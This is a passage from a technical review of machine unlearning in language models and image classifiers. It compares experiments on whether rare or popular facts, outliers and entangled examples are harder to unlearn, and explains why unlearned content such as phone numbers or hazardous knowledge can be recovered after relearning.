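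Results from another method, UNDIAL, support their conclusion in both models. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier output with the targeted tokens made less likely. In the fine-tuned model, it lowered the score for rare facts to 0.65 and for popular facts only to 0.87, and it barely reduced performance on the retain set. In the pretrained model, the scores were 0.56 for rare facts and 0.75 for popular ones. The unlearning method can therefore determine which kind of fact looks harder to unlearn, even in the same model.

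### The cost of removal in UNLamb

In UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned every model on all the questions before unlearning any of them. They compared forget sets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the benchmark, or 582, 1,160 and 1,750 facts. With the smallest sets, all four methods removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered the 8B model's ROUGE-L score from 0.97 to 0.91 for rare facts and from 1.00 to 0.99 for popular ones.

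With 10 per cent sets, the results depended on the method. Gradient difference and RMU removed more of the rare facts, while gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular ones. Gradient ascent left rare facts at 0.63 and popular facts at 0.19, and NPO left them at 0.76 and 0.41. Gradient ascent also did much more damage when it removed popular facts. Recall on the retain set fell from 0.99 to 0.41, compared with a fall to 0.87 when it removed rare facts.

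A low score on popular facts means little if the model has also lost everything else, so a fair comparison has to consider the scores on both. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend a method for each kind of fact and each larger forget set that balances removing the target facts against damaging the model's other knowledge. These results are for the 8B model.

| Forget set | Recommended method | Target recall before | Target recall after | Retain-set recall after |
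|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, rare | Gradient ascent | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 10%, popular | NPO | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 15%, rare | Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 15%, popular | Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Recall on the retain set started at 0.99 in every case. At 10 per cent, the recommended settings removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, with nearly the same damage. At 15 per cent, they removed similar amounts of both, and removing the popular facts did less damage. In this comparison, popular facts were no harder to remove from the 8B model than rare ones, and perhaps easier.

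Borisiuk and colleagues also state that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings, but their tests of learning rates at 15 per cent don't show this. Of the twelve combinations of method and learning rate, seven left less recall of popular facts than of rare ones, four left more, and one reduced both to zero. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent halved recall of popular facts and barely changed recall of rare ones. All the UNLamb experiments used the same random seed, so small differences may not recur with a different seed.

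The smaller models' results fit the headline finding better. In the 3B model, gradient difference lowered recall of rare facts from 0.21 to 0.05 and of popular facts from 0.82 to 0.53. But this model had hardly learned the rare facts during fine-tuning, and Borisiuk and colleagues consider the 1B and 3B results hard to interpret.

### Results from Gemma

Borisiuk and colleagues also ran both benchmarks on Google's Gemma 7B. In UNLamb, the Gemma results support their conclusion more clearly than the LLaMA results do. With the 10 per cent forget sets, gradient ascent lowered recall of rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25 and of popular ones from 0.91 to 0.85. The other methods gave similar results, except that RMU lowered recall of popular facts to 0.74 and severely damaged performance on the retain set.

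In DUET, the Gemma results are nearly the reverse of the LLaMA results. Popular facts were easier to remove from the pretrained model. NPO lowered their ROUGE-L from 0.70 to 0.43, while rare facts went from 0.52 to 0.47. After fine-tuning, popular facts barely changed under NPO or gradient difference, staying above 0.96, while rare facts fell to about a third. Gradient ascent erased the popular facts completely but also removed two-thirds of the retain-set recall.

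Gemma follows LLaMA's pattern only after fine-tuning, and then under only two of the three methods, although Borisiuk and colleagues describe it as showing "the same qualitative patterns as LLaMA". Fine-tuning removed the resistance of popular facts to unlearning in LLaMA but created it in Gemma. They suggest that Wikipedia popularity may be a poorer guide to Gemma's training data, which could explain a weak effect but not easily a reversed one.

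The two benchmarks show that a fact's popularity affects unlearning, often strongly, but they don't establish that popular facts are harder to unlearn in general. They also give little support to the long-tail hypothesis, because the cases in which rare facts were more resistant come mainly from one model that had learned those facts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning.

### Why frequent facts might resist

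Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident about frequent facts than rare ones. Gradient ascent would then push less strongly against a frequent fact at first. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token answer with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the answer's own score is 1 − p. The initial push on that score is therefore 0.1 if p is 0.9, but only 0.001 if p is 0.999.

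As the probability falls, the push grows towards its full size. A fact the model predicts with high probability should therefore change little under weak unlearning and then be lost quickly. The gradient ascent results in UNLamb fit this pattern. Popular facts lost less recall than rare ones with the 5 per cent forget set and much more with the 10 per cent set. Many optimisers, the algorithms that turn derivatives into weight changes, rescale each step, so the effect may be much smaller in practice than in this calculation.

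The other reason, Borisiuk and colleagues argue, is that a model encodes popular facts redundantly because they appear in many training documents. For example, a model may have learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland from encyclopaedias, news reports, timetables and quizzes. Unlearning usually targets a few question forms, so it may weaken the paths from those questions to the answer while leaving others usable. A stronger attempt to weaken every path may damage related knowledge.

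The biography experiment fits this account well. Krishnan and colleagues used only questions for unlearning, and the frequent facts survived in the biography format. But the experiment measured only what the models could output, so it can't show whether frequent facts were stored in more places than rare ones or more strongly in one place.

Evidence from the ranking of correct answers is mixed. In DUET, Borisiuk and colleagues measured where the correct answer ranked among all possible next tokens. In the pretrained LLaMA, gradient ascent pushed the average rank of rare answers down from 9 to 230, but that of popular answers only from 34 to 42. This suggests that rare facts are easier to unlearn. But the rare answers had the better average rank before unlearning, which is odd if the model had stored popular facts more strongly. In the fine-tuned model, gradient ascent improved the average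 rank of rare answers from 111 to 50, even though ROUGE-L on the same facts fell from 0.99 to 0.35. A few extreme ranks can dominate an average, so average rank is a poor measure of how strongly a typical fact is stored.

Cheng and Agarwal (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, compared how a model internally processes examples that are easy and hard to unlearn. The easy ones depended on shorter pathways in the early and middle parts of the model, and the hard ones on longer pathways that ended closer to the output. Their measure doesn't depend on how often an example appeared in training, but frequency would be connected to difficulty if frequent facts used the longer pathways.

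### What else differs between rare and frequent facts

The first difference is **recall before unlearning**. The original 8B model in UNLamb scored 0.536 on the popular facts and only 0.051 on the rare ones. When the starting scores are this unequal, which kind of fact looks harder to unlearn can depend on whether researchers measure the relative or the absolute loss of recall. In the 3B example above, the rare facts look easier to unlearn in relative terms, because they lost 77 per cent of their recall and the popular ones lost 36 per cent, but the popular facts look easier in absolute terms, with a loss of 0.29 against 0.16.

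A forget set that includes facts the model doesn't know can also harm the model. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), forget sets that don't match what a model has memorised destabilise unlearning and lower its overall performance. A forget set of rare facts is more likely to have this problem, so some of the damage that researchers attribute to removing rare knowledge could come from trying to remove knowledge the model doesn't have.

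DUET reduces the problem by keeping only questions that the pretrained LLaMA could answer approximately. Even so, the judge rated 92 per cent of the model's answers about popular city facts as correct and 58 per cent of those about rare ones. Some of the rare questions also contain most of their own answer, so a model could answer them correctly even after perfect unlearning. One asks who founded Welch's (Thomas Bramwell Welch), and another asks what cowpunk is a subclass of (punk music).

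Fine-tuning equalises recall of rare and popular facts, but it also means that the experiment partly compares recently taught facts with facts from pretraining. In UNLamb, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's recall of rare facts from about 0.05 to 0.97. Nearly all the rare knowledge that the researchers then removed had therefore come from five passes through a list of questions and answers, while about half of the popular knowledge was there before fine-tuning.

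*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text lost pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, averaged over eight unlearning methods. It also gives a theoretical reason. For knowledge added by fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning already meets the forgetting target and has lost nothing it originally knew. No such model exists for pretrained knowledge, and under the paper's assumptions, removing that knowledge always causes some loss of other knowledge.

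If this argument holds for UNLamb, rare facts should be easier to remove for reasons unrelated to their frequency. Undoing the fine-tuning would return scores to about 0.05 for rare facts but only to about 0.54 for popular ones. Yet in the 8B model, gradient ascent and NPO left scores for rare facts far above 0.05 and pushed those for popular facts below 0.54, so these methods were evidently doing something other than reversing the fine-tuning. The argument may explain more of the Gemma results, in which scores fell for rare facts but not for popular ones.

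A person who asks for a phone number to be deleted usually wants it removed from what a model learned in pretraining. The pretrained results in DUET and the OLMo experiment are closer to that case than anything in UNLamb. In both, popular or frequent facts were harder to unlearn, except in the pretrained Gemma.

Popularity is also only a rough measure of fact frequency, as the weak match between Wikidata statements and mentions in Dolma suggests. DUET adds together the links for both entities in a fact. The fact that Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is in France therefore counts as popular, mainly because France has so many links. The score is a poor guide to how often people write about Cayenne.

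The "rare" groups contain almost no facts that appear only once. In the OLMo experiment, the low-count book facts had 101 to 152 co-occurrences and the low-count Wikipedia facts had 210 to 239. Under Zipf's law with s = 1, these facts would be among the most frequent 1% of all facts. Only the capitals include any pair with a count of one, and their median count is nearly 5,000.

Popularity benchmarks have the same limitation, since every subject has at least a Wikidata entry. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a set of "Less Prominent Facts", chosen because they should have fewer connections in the training text than topics like Harry Potter. The set still includes topics that have whole books written about them, such as the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials.

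All these experiments therefore compare frequent facts with very frequent ones. They don't show whether the trend continues down to facts that occur only once. If it does, the rarest facts are the easiest to remove. But the trend might reverse, because a model that has kept a detail after one exposure must have stored it in an unusual way.

### What a name-based test can miss

Rare facts may also seem more thoroughly removed than they are. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests unlearned models with questions that never name their subject. The model reads one fact about an unnamed person, product or company and must choose another fact about the same subject from a list. Maharjan and Liu used NPO, with a penalty for changes to other knowledge, to unlearn subjects from the top and bottom tenths of a popularity ranking, then compared the two groups.

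For popular subjects, the models wrote the supposedly forgotten name in their reasoning more than 74 per cent of the time. For less known subjects they never did, but they still chose the right fact 60 to 90 per cent of the time. Maharjan and Liu conclude that leaks about less known subjects are the more serious privacy risk, because a name filter wouldn't detect them.

This is the best evidence among the popularity studies that traces of rare subjects can remain after unlearning, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. Some pairs of facts go together naturally, so a model could match them without having stored anything about the person. In a separate check, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and told it not to name the subject while reasoning, and it still got 63 per cent right. To show that the 60 to 90 per cent scores come from residual memory,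 they would need to compare them with those of a model never trained on those subjects.

The experiment also shows little about isolated details, such as a private phone number that appears on a single page with no related facts. Even the obscure subjects had Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences, so the models had several connected facts to learn about each one.

### Unlearning at known duplicate counts

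A direct test would use the same kind of item throughout, vary only the number of copies in the training data, and measure how much the model still recalls after unlearning at each count. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this.

The closest study is *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which introduces CodeEraser, an unlearning method for models that write code. CodeEraser applies gradient ascent to the sensitive part of a code sample, such as a password or email address, and ordinary training to the code around it. In one experiment, the researchers grouped memorised samples by how many duplicates they had: 5 to 9, 10 to 24, 25 to 49, and 50 or more. They unlearned 16 samples from each group and then tested the model's ability to write programs.

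The model kept more of its coding ability after unlearning samples from the lowest and highest bands than from the two in between, so the loss didn't simply grow with the number of copies. The researchers suggest that samples with few copies are outliers with little influence on the model, and that removing heavily copied ones reduces overfitting, but they didn't test either explanation. The results show only how unlearning affected coding ability, because the researchers didn't report for each band how much of the sensitive content someone could still extract.

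The Hubble models would allow a better test because their duplicate counts were assigned at random. Wei and colleagues have used them for unlearning, but only with texts that appeared 256 times. They tried RMU and two other methods on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, aiming to remove half of those texts and keep the other half. None of the methods reduced memorisation of the first half to the level of a model that had never seen it while leaving everything else intact. The experiment shows that heavily duplicated text is hard to remove cleanly, but without results at lower counts it can't show whether rarer text is easier to remove.

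Researchers running such a test would also have to decide whether to unlearn facts with different counts separately or together. Krishnan et al. and Borisiuk et al. kept rare and frequent facts in separate forget sets, but a real batch of deletion requests would mix them. *FaLW* (2026) studies forget sets in which some classes have many more examples than others. Standard methods typically removed too little of the large classes and too much of the small ones, and the error was greater for the small classes. These were classes of examples, not individual facts, but the result suggests that using the same settings for a whole mixed batch could leave frequent details recoverable while damaging knowledge related to the rare ones.

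Extending the test to details that appear only once in the training data would be the hardest part, because the Hubble models retained so little from one exposure. The few such details that a model could produce before unlearning would probably be unusual in other ways too, so comparing details only by how often they appear would no longer be enough.

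## Are unusual examples harder to unlearn, however often they appear?

The evidence that long-tail examples resist unlearning is stronger when "long tail" means unusual content or a small group than when it means few copies. Even among examples with the same number of copies, some are much harder to unlearn than others. Two properties help predict which ones: how much the model depends on the example, and how closely the example is mixed with material the model should keep. Neither property is the same as being unusual, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

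### Emails with a rare area code

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) tested language models on real personal details. In the Enron emails, the Houston area code 713 occurs 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, occurs once. Researchers usually test unlearning on a random sample of the training data, and such a sample would almost certainly miss the Allentown number.

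For their main comparison, Wei, Li and colleagues took a random forget set of emails with phone numbers and made a second version in which they changed only the area code, to 484. They trained a model on each version, unlearned the same emails from both and compared the results with a model retrained without those emails. Their measure was

PrivLeak = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained

where A is the membership inference score for telling emails in the forget set from emails outside the training data. A PrivLeak of zero means that the attack does no better or worse on the unlearned model than on the retrained one.

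They ran similar tests on two other datasets, changing details such as the year of a legal judgment. Across six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two models, the altered examples leaked at least 20 per cent more than the originals in most cases. Topic, length and writing style can't explain the difference, because the two versions were otherwise identical. A likely reason is that the retained emails contained many Houston numbers and almost no Allentown ones. The model had therefore learned about 484 almost entirely from the forget set, so unlearning had to remove more of what it had learned.

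Dividing by A_retrained may exaggerate the effect a little. A retrained model would assign a low probability to an unfamiliar area code, which lowers A_retrained and raises PrivLeak. But to produce the whole 20 per cent, A_retrained would have to fall from 0.50 to about 0.42, which is a large drop for three digits in an email to cause.

This is good evidence that details from a small group can be harder to unlearn, but it doesn't extend to details with few copies. After the researchers changed the emails, every email in the forget set contained the code 484, so the model saw it many times. The attacks also tested whether an email had been in the training data, which is easier than getting the model to output someone's number.

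### Memorisation and entanglement

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024), the researchers looked for general causes of difficulty in image classifiers. They ranked training images by Feldman's memorisation score, the drop in a model's accuracy on an example when training leaves that example out. They then built forget sets of 3,000 images with the lowest scores, scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores. They measured success as

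ToW = (1 − |Δ_forget|) × (1 − |Δ_retain|) × (1 − |Δ_test|)

where each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one, on the forget set, the retain set or new images. ToW stands for "tug-of-war", and a score of 1 means that the accuracies match exactly.

Most methods scored lower on more memorised images. This follows partly from the definitions. If an image has a memorisation score near zero, a retrained model labels it about as well as the original does, so leaving the model alone is already close to perfect unlearning. But if the original model labels every image in the forget set correctly and a retrained one would get only 10 per cent right, leaving the model alone gives a ToW of at most 0.1. In the experiment, most approximate methods closed only part of this gap.

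Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set did the opposite and scored best on highly memorised images. They reduce accuracy sharply, which is correct for images a retrained model would get wrong but excessive for images it would still get right. Refusal training is the nearest equivalent for language models, since it also teaches a replacement answer. Refusal training removed almost nothing in Krishnan and colleagues' biography experiment, so this exception may not apply to text.

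Zhao and colleagues also studied entanglement, the degree to which the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal representation. Each image's representation is a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. With V for the average squared distance of a set's points from their own centre, and D for the distance from that centre to the centre of all the data,

entanglement = (V_retain + V_forget) / (½ (D²_retain + D²_forget))

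The value is high when both sets are widely spread around nearly the same centre. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhao and colleagues compared forget sets with values of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one, and the wrong-label methods did very badly. They suggest that pushing one image towards a wrong label also pushes similar retained images towards it.

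The model has to memorise unusual examples, which makes them harder to unlearn. Lying apart from other examples would make them easier to unlearn and might cancel out this effect, but Zhao and colleagues found fairly high entanglement at all three levels of memorisation. An image that looks unusual or has the wrong label can still lie among ordinary images inside the model.

Treating the groups separately improved the results. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set at once, by further training on the retain set, ToW was 0.85. Splitting the forget set into three random parts and unlearning them in turn lowered ToW to 0.71, while splitting it by memorisation score raised ToW to 0.94. The best result, 0.97, came from using a different method for each part and doing nothing to the least memorised third.

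### Why easily attacked images can look easier to forget

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*. They compared 100 training images that were especially vulnerable to a privacy attack, such as membership inference or image reconstruction, with 100 random ones, and concluded that the vulnerable images are easier to unlearn. They describe these images as usually atypical, ambiguous or under-represented.

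They based this partly on accuracy, which fell further on the vulnerable images after unlearning. But it also fell further when they retrained the model without those images, which is the standard unlearning should match. The table shows the percentage of images chosen by membership inference that were labelled correctly after gradient ascent and after retraining. The original models labelled all of them correctly.

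| Dataset | Random, gradient ascent | Random, retrained | Vulnerable, gradient ascent | Vulnerable, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 82 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95 | 82 | 70 | 52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93 | 55 | 65 | 31 |

On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent left accuracy 18 points too high for the vulnerable images and 13 points too high for the random ones. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 34 points too high for the vulnerable images and 38 for the random ones. On MNIST, gradient ascent removed too much from the vulnerable images. Each group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. These figures don't show that vulnerable images are consistently easier or harder to unlearn.

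Chen and colleagues also measured how long a model takes to relearn the images. The vulnerable ones took longer, which they interpret as a sign that less knowledge remained. However, a model may also take longer to learn an unusual image the first time, because little of what it learns from other images applies to that one. Relearning time therefore has to be compared with the time a retrained model needs to learn the same images.

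Their "tail", the 20 per cent of images in each class on which the original model was least confident, is also mild. In every CIFAR-10 class, the model's average confidence was still at least 0.99 on the images vulnerable to reconstruction, compared with about 0.999 on the random ones.

The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues is therefore mostly about what "easy" means. Both groups found that accuracy can drop sharply on images the model had to memorise. Chen and colleagues count a large drop as easy unlearning, whereas Zhao and colleagues ask whether the drop is the right size. The two standards are nearly the same for a phone number. A model retrained without the number has almost no chance of producing its seven random digits, so unlearning should have removed any recall above that level.

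### Small classes in a forget set

The forget sets in *FaLW* have Zipf-like class sizes, with the number of images in the class of rank k proportional to 1/k^γ, where γ is between 0 and 2. The paper compares each unlearned model with a retrained one. It calls an image under-forgotten if the unlearned model gives the image's correct label too much probability, and over-forgotten if the model gives it too little.

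With 30 per cent of CIFAR-100 in the forget set, a wrong-label method called SalUn went from forgetting too much on average to forgetting too little as the classes became more unequal in size. With equal classes (γ = 0), its accuracy on the forget set was 56.9 per cent, against 59.1 per cent for retraining. With γ = 2, it was 4.8 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for retraining. As the imbalance grew, SalUn increasingly under-forgot images from the large classes and over-forgot images from the small ones.

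*FaLW* proposes a correction that changes the weight of each image in the forget term during unlearning:

weight = 1 + sign(z) · tanh(|z|)^(1/B), with z = (p − μ)/σ

p is the probability that the current model gives the correct label, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability for unseen images of the same class. The weight approaches 2 when the model still recognises an image much better than unseen images of its class, and 0 when it has over-forgotten the image. B is larger for classes with fewer images in the forget set, so their weights react more strongly.

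Even with this correction, the errors were very uneven across classes. At γ = 2, overall accuracy on the forget set was only 1.1 points above that of retraining, but this average mostly reflects the large classes. Accuracy was 1.3 points too high on the large classes and 13 points too low on the small ones. Without the adjustment for class size, accuracy on the small classes was nearly 19 points too low.

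"Small" refers only to a class's number of images in the forget set, so this is not evidence about rare items. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, so a class with few images in the forget set has many left in the retain set. A retrained model would still recognise that class, so the likely error is removing too much. The retrained model's accuracy of 1.8 per cent suggests that the large forget classes may have almost no retained images.

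A private phone number with all its copies in the forget set is more like one of the large classes, in that nothing in the retain set supports it. If the experiment's result carries over, too much of the number would remain after unlearning. But the comparison is loose, since a large class contains hundreds of different images and a phone number is a single detail.

The correction would be useful for phone numbers if developers had a suitable reference group of comparable numbers that were not in the training data. They could then stop unlearning a number once the model gives it no more probability than the numbers in that group.

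### One outlier in a convex model

*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) proves that unlearning a single example can take longer than retraining from scratch if that example is sufficiently unlike the retain set.

The proof covers a procedure in which a developer first trains a model to nearly the lowest possible loss on all the data. To unlearn an example, the developer continues training from those weights until the loss on the retain set is nearly as low as possible, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. This saves time only if the weights that minimise the two losses are close together.

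Allouah and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and has upper and lower limits on its curvature. They let the forgotten example be anything. They show that for any retain set and any distance, there is a loss function and a single example whose removal moves the lowest point by exactly that distance.

In a model that only estimates an average, with the loss ½‖θ − z‖² for each example z, the best θ is the mean of the data. Adding one example at a distance D from the mean of the others moves the mean by D/n, where n is the total number of examples. However large n is, a large enough D can move the mean any distance, possibly leaving it farther from the target than a fresh starting point would be.

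The extra time grows slowly because, for these losses, it depends on the logarithm of the distance. If each step halves the remaining distance, starting 1,000 times farther away takes about ten more steps. In a small regression experiment with 1,000 examples, Allouah and colleagues found that unlearning could be ten times slower after ordinary training than after a more robust alternative.

That alternative discards the most extreme gradients for each weight at every training step and averages the rest. The time needed for unlearning then no longer depends on how unusual the forgotten data are. But when unusual examples are useful, the method could make the model less accurate on the rare cases they represent, as Feldman argues happens when a learner ignores such examples.

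Little of this applies directly to a phone number in a language model. The proof doesn't cover language models, because their loss has many low points. A page of text also can't be arbitrarily far from other text, because both use the same finite vocabulary. Even in the convex case, if there is a limit on how steeply any one example's loss can change, the bound on how far one example can move the lowest point shrinks as the dataset grows.

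The theorem is also about the time needed to reach a guaranteed result. In practice, developers usually run a short unlearning procedure without a guarantee and then test what remains. An outlier that needs more time might remain after such a procedure, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

### Uneven unlearning in language models

Unlearning is uneven in language models too, even when every target is strongly memorised. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) took 32 passages of 200 tokens each that were easy to extract from GPT-Neo models. They applied gradient ascent to the 1.3-billion-parameter model until average memorisation accuracy was no higher than the 33 per cent typical of unseen text.

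By that standard the model had forgotten the passages, but five of the 32 still scored above 60 per cent and eight scored below 10 per cent. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou regard both extremes as privacy problems, because an unnaturally low score can also reveal that someone asked for a passage to be removed. They propose applying gradient ascent only to passages that score above a chosen limit and updating the list after each pass. An average therefore can't show that any one person's details are gone, although the test doesn't establish whether the surviving passages were unusual.

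Cheng and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict difficulty from a model's circuits, the internal connections that produce a particular answer. They first found reference examples that were easy or hard to unlearn, by searching for those whose loss rose most or least after unlearning. They then scored every other example as

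difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

where s_easy and s_hard measure how closely the example's circuit resembles those of the two reference groups. The score runs from 0 for easy to 1 for hard.

They tested the difficulty score on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Unlearning efficacy, which is 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, averaged 57.8 over four methods on the standard forget set. It fell to 43.7 on examples scored as hard and rose to 61.1 on those scored as easy. Unlearning the hard set also damaged retained knowledge slightly more.

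Each TOFU question appears equally often in the fine-tuning data, so duplicate counts can't explain these differences, although some facts about an author recur in several questions. Atypical content may not explain them either, because the score had almost no correlation with text length and the most common words in both groups were similar, including "genre", "books" and "author". Hard examples used a wider variety of connections, many of which few other examples shared. Unusual facts might also use such connections, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

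There is also no agreed measure of how hard an example is to unlearn. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, depends on how much an example's probability changes when the model's weights are slightly disturbed. An example whose probability barely changes counts as hard. On TOFU, the correlation between the two difficulty scores was −0.27, so examples that were hard by one score were slightly more likely to be easy by the other. A claim that rare details are "intrinsically" hard to unlearn would therefore depend on the score used.

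### Facts that share a paragraph

A fact can also be hard to remove because of the text around it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, each worded three ways. In one version of the data, every fact had its own short text. In another, several facts shared a paragraph. Both versions used the same number of wordings, so any difference in unlearning came from how the text grouped the facts.

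The researchers strengthened the unlearning step by step and plotted the retained knowledge against the targeted knowledge still in the model. They summarised each curve by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, so the method is not selective.

When each fact had its own text, the area was generally around 0.6 or higher. When the targeted facts shared paragraphs with facts the model should keep, it was close to 0.5 in all the main tests but one, in which gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B still had some effect. Unlearning worked better when the target was everything in a paragraph, or when each fact in a shared paragraph had its own sentence.

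A typical contact page puts someone's name, employer and phone number close together. If that person wants the number removed but the employer kept, the request resembles the hardest condition in this experiment. Deleting the whole record would probably be easier. The difficulty doesn't depend on how unusual the number is, and it could affect a number that appears on one page as much as a number that appears in 500 email signatures. But the experiment used only fine-tuned models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for facts learned in pretraining.

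### Applying this to a phone number

Suppose a private phone number with a rare area code appears on one page of the training data, in a sentence that also names the person's employer. Based on Wei, Li and colleagues' results, both the area code and the employer's name should make the number harder to unlearn. But the model has probably stored very little of the number after one exposure. If it has stored nothing, a model retrained without that page would behave the same way, so there is nothing to remove.

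Common unlearning methods don't take this into account. Gradient ascent, and NPO at the start, make the largest updates for details the model hasn't memorised. Including many such numbers in a forget set could therefore damage related knowledge without making anyone's details safer, much as the wrong-label methods did with barely memorised images.

But if the model can produce the number, that recall depends almost entirely on the pages that contain it, because nobody can infer random digits from other text. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the number is highly memorised, and their results suggest that it would be hard to remove with most methods.

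This also depends on how many of those pages are in the forget set. If the number appears at the bottom of 500 emails and a developer unlearns only one of them, retraining without that email would change almost nothing, because the other 499 still contain the number. By the formal definition, unlearning can then succeed with little change to the model, even if the model still gives out the number. If all 500 emails are in the forget set, perfect unlearning has to remove the number completely, which is much harder.

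Unusual content therefore seems to make unlearning harder mainly for details that a model has stored. Models store few details that appear only once in their training data, judging by how rarely they reproduced such email addresses in the Enron tests.

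## Why can removed content still be recalled?

Common unlearning methods train a model to stop giving an answer in the form the developer tests, but they can leave most of the stored information in place. The content may then return when someone rewords the question, trains the model on other text or stores its weights at lower precision. This explanation applies both to a date that appears in thousands of documents and to a phone number that appears on one page, provided the model has learned them. It also applies when the forget set contains every copy of the content.

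### Losing the answer but keeping the information

Any change to the weights that lowers the probability p of the correct answer also lowers the forget terms of gradient ascent and NPO. In the earlier example, unlearning cut the probability of a phone number from 0.9 to 0.009. If the number were a single token, subtracting 6.9 from the model's score for it would have the same effect, even with every earlier step of the calculation unchanged, and adding 6.9 back would restore the original probability. The loss would be the same if p had fallen because the model no longer contained the number.

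Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, argue that something similar happens in real models, where small changes to the weights near the output can distort test scores while leaving the model's internal features intact.

RMU changes the model's internal features, or hidden states, but these are only what the weights produce for one input. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that simple classifiers can't read the targeted knowledge from the hidden states of RMU models, but people have obtained it with specially written prompts.

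Most forget losses also treat a text as a series of separate predictions. They lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, which doesn't necessarily break the links between different parts of the text. Hu, Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with lists of common first names in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise the lists, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then trained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", although none of the new training text contained "Mark".

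Developers can miss such links if they test only the output. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what it still knows. That assumption failed for Krishnan and colleagues' small models, which could no longer answer the questions but still filled in the same facts in biographies.

### A stricter definition of removal

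Deeb and Roger define removal by what the weights depend on. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the correct answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would then have been no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition suits answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as the random digits of a phone number.

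By this standard, the phone number with a probability of 0.009 is hidden but not removed. If it has seven random digits, a blind guess has a one in ten million chance of matching it, and the model is still 90,000 times as likely to produce it. Lowering its probability far below one in ten million wouldn't remove it either, because a model that gives one particular number an unusually low probability still depends on that number.

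Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability p of the removed detail with no stopping point, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates the further p falls below its original value. Neither of these usual objectives is designed to bring p to the level of a guess.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the dates of major twentieth-century events, and used unlearning to try to remove them all from Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model had lost those facts, learning when one event happened shouldn't help it give the date of another.

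They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, keeping only settings that lowered performance on retained material by 5 per cent or less. For facts learned in pretraining, they report a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent for every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on facts held out of the retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. Because both models were retrained, practice with the question format can't explain the result.

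The 88 per cent recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 70 per cent on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25 per cent by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would then mean that most of the knowledge had still returned, about 81 per cent after correcting for guessing.

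### Recall after training on related text

A person who wants to recover content won't usually have other parts of the forget set. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried further training on public text related to the target but without the answers. In one test, they unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had another language model score its answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and further training on general articles raised it back to between 5.08 and 5.2.

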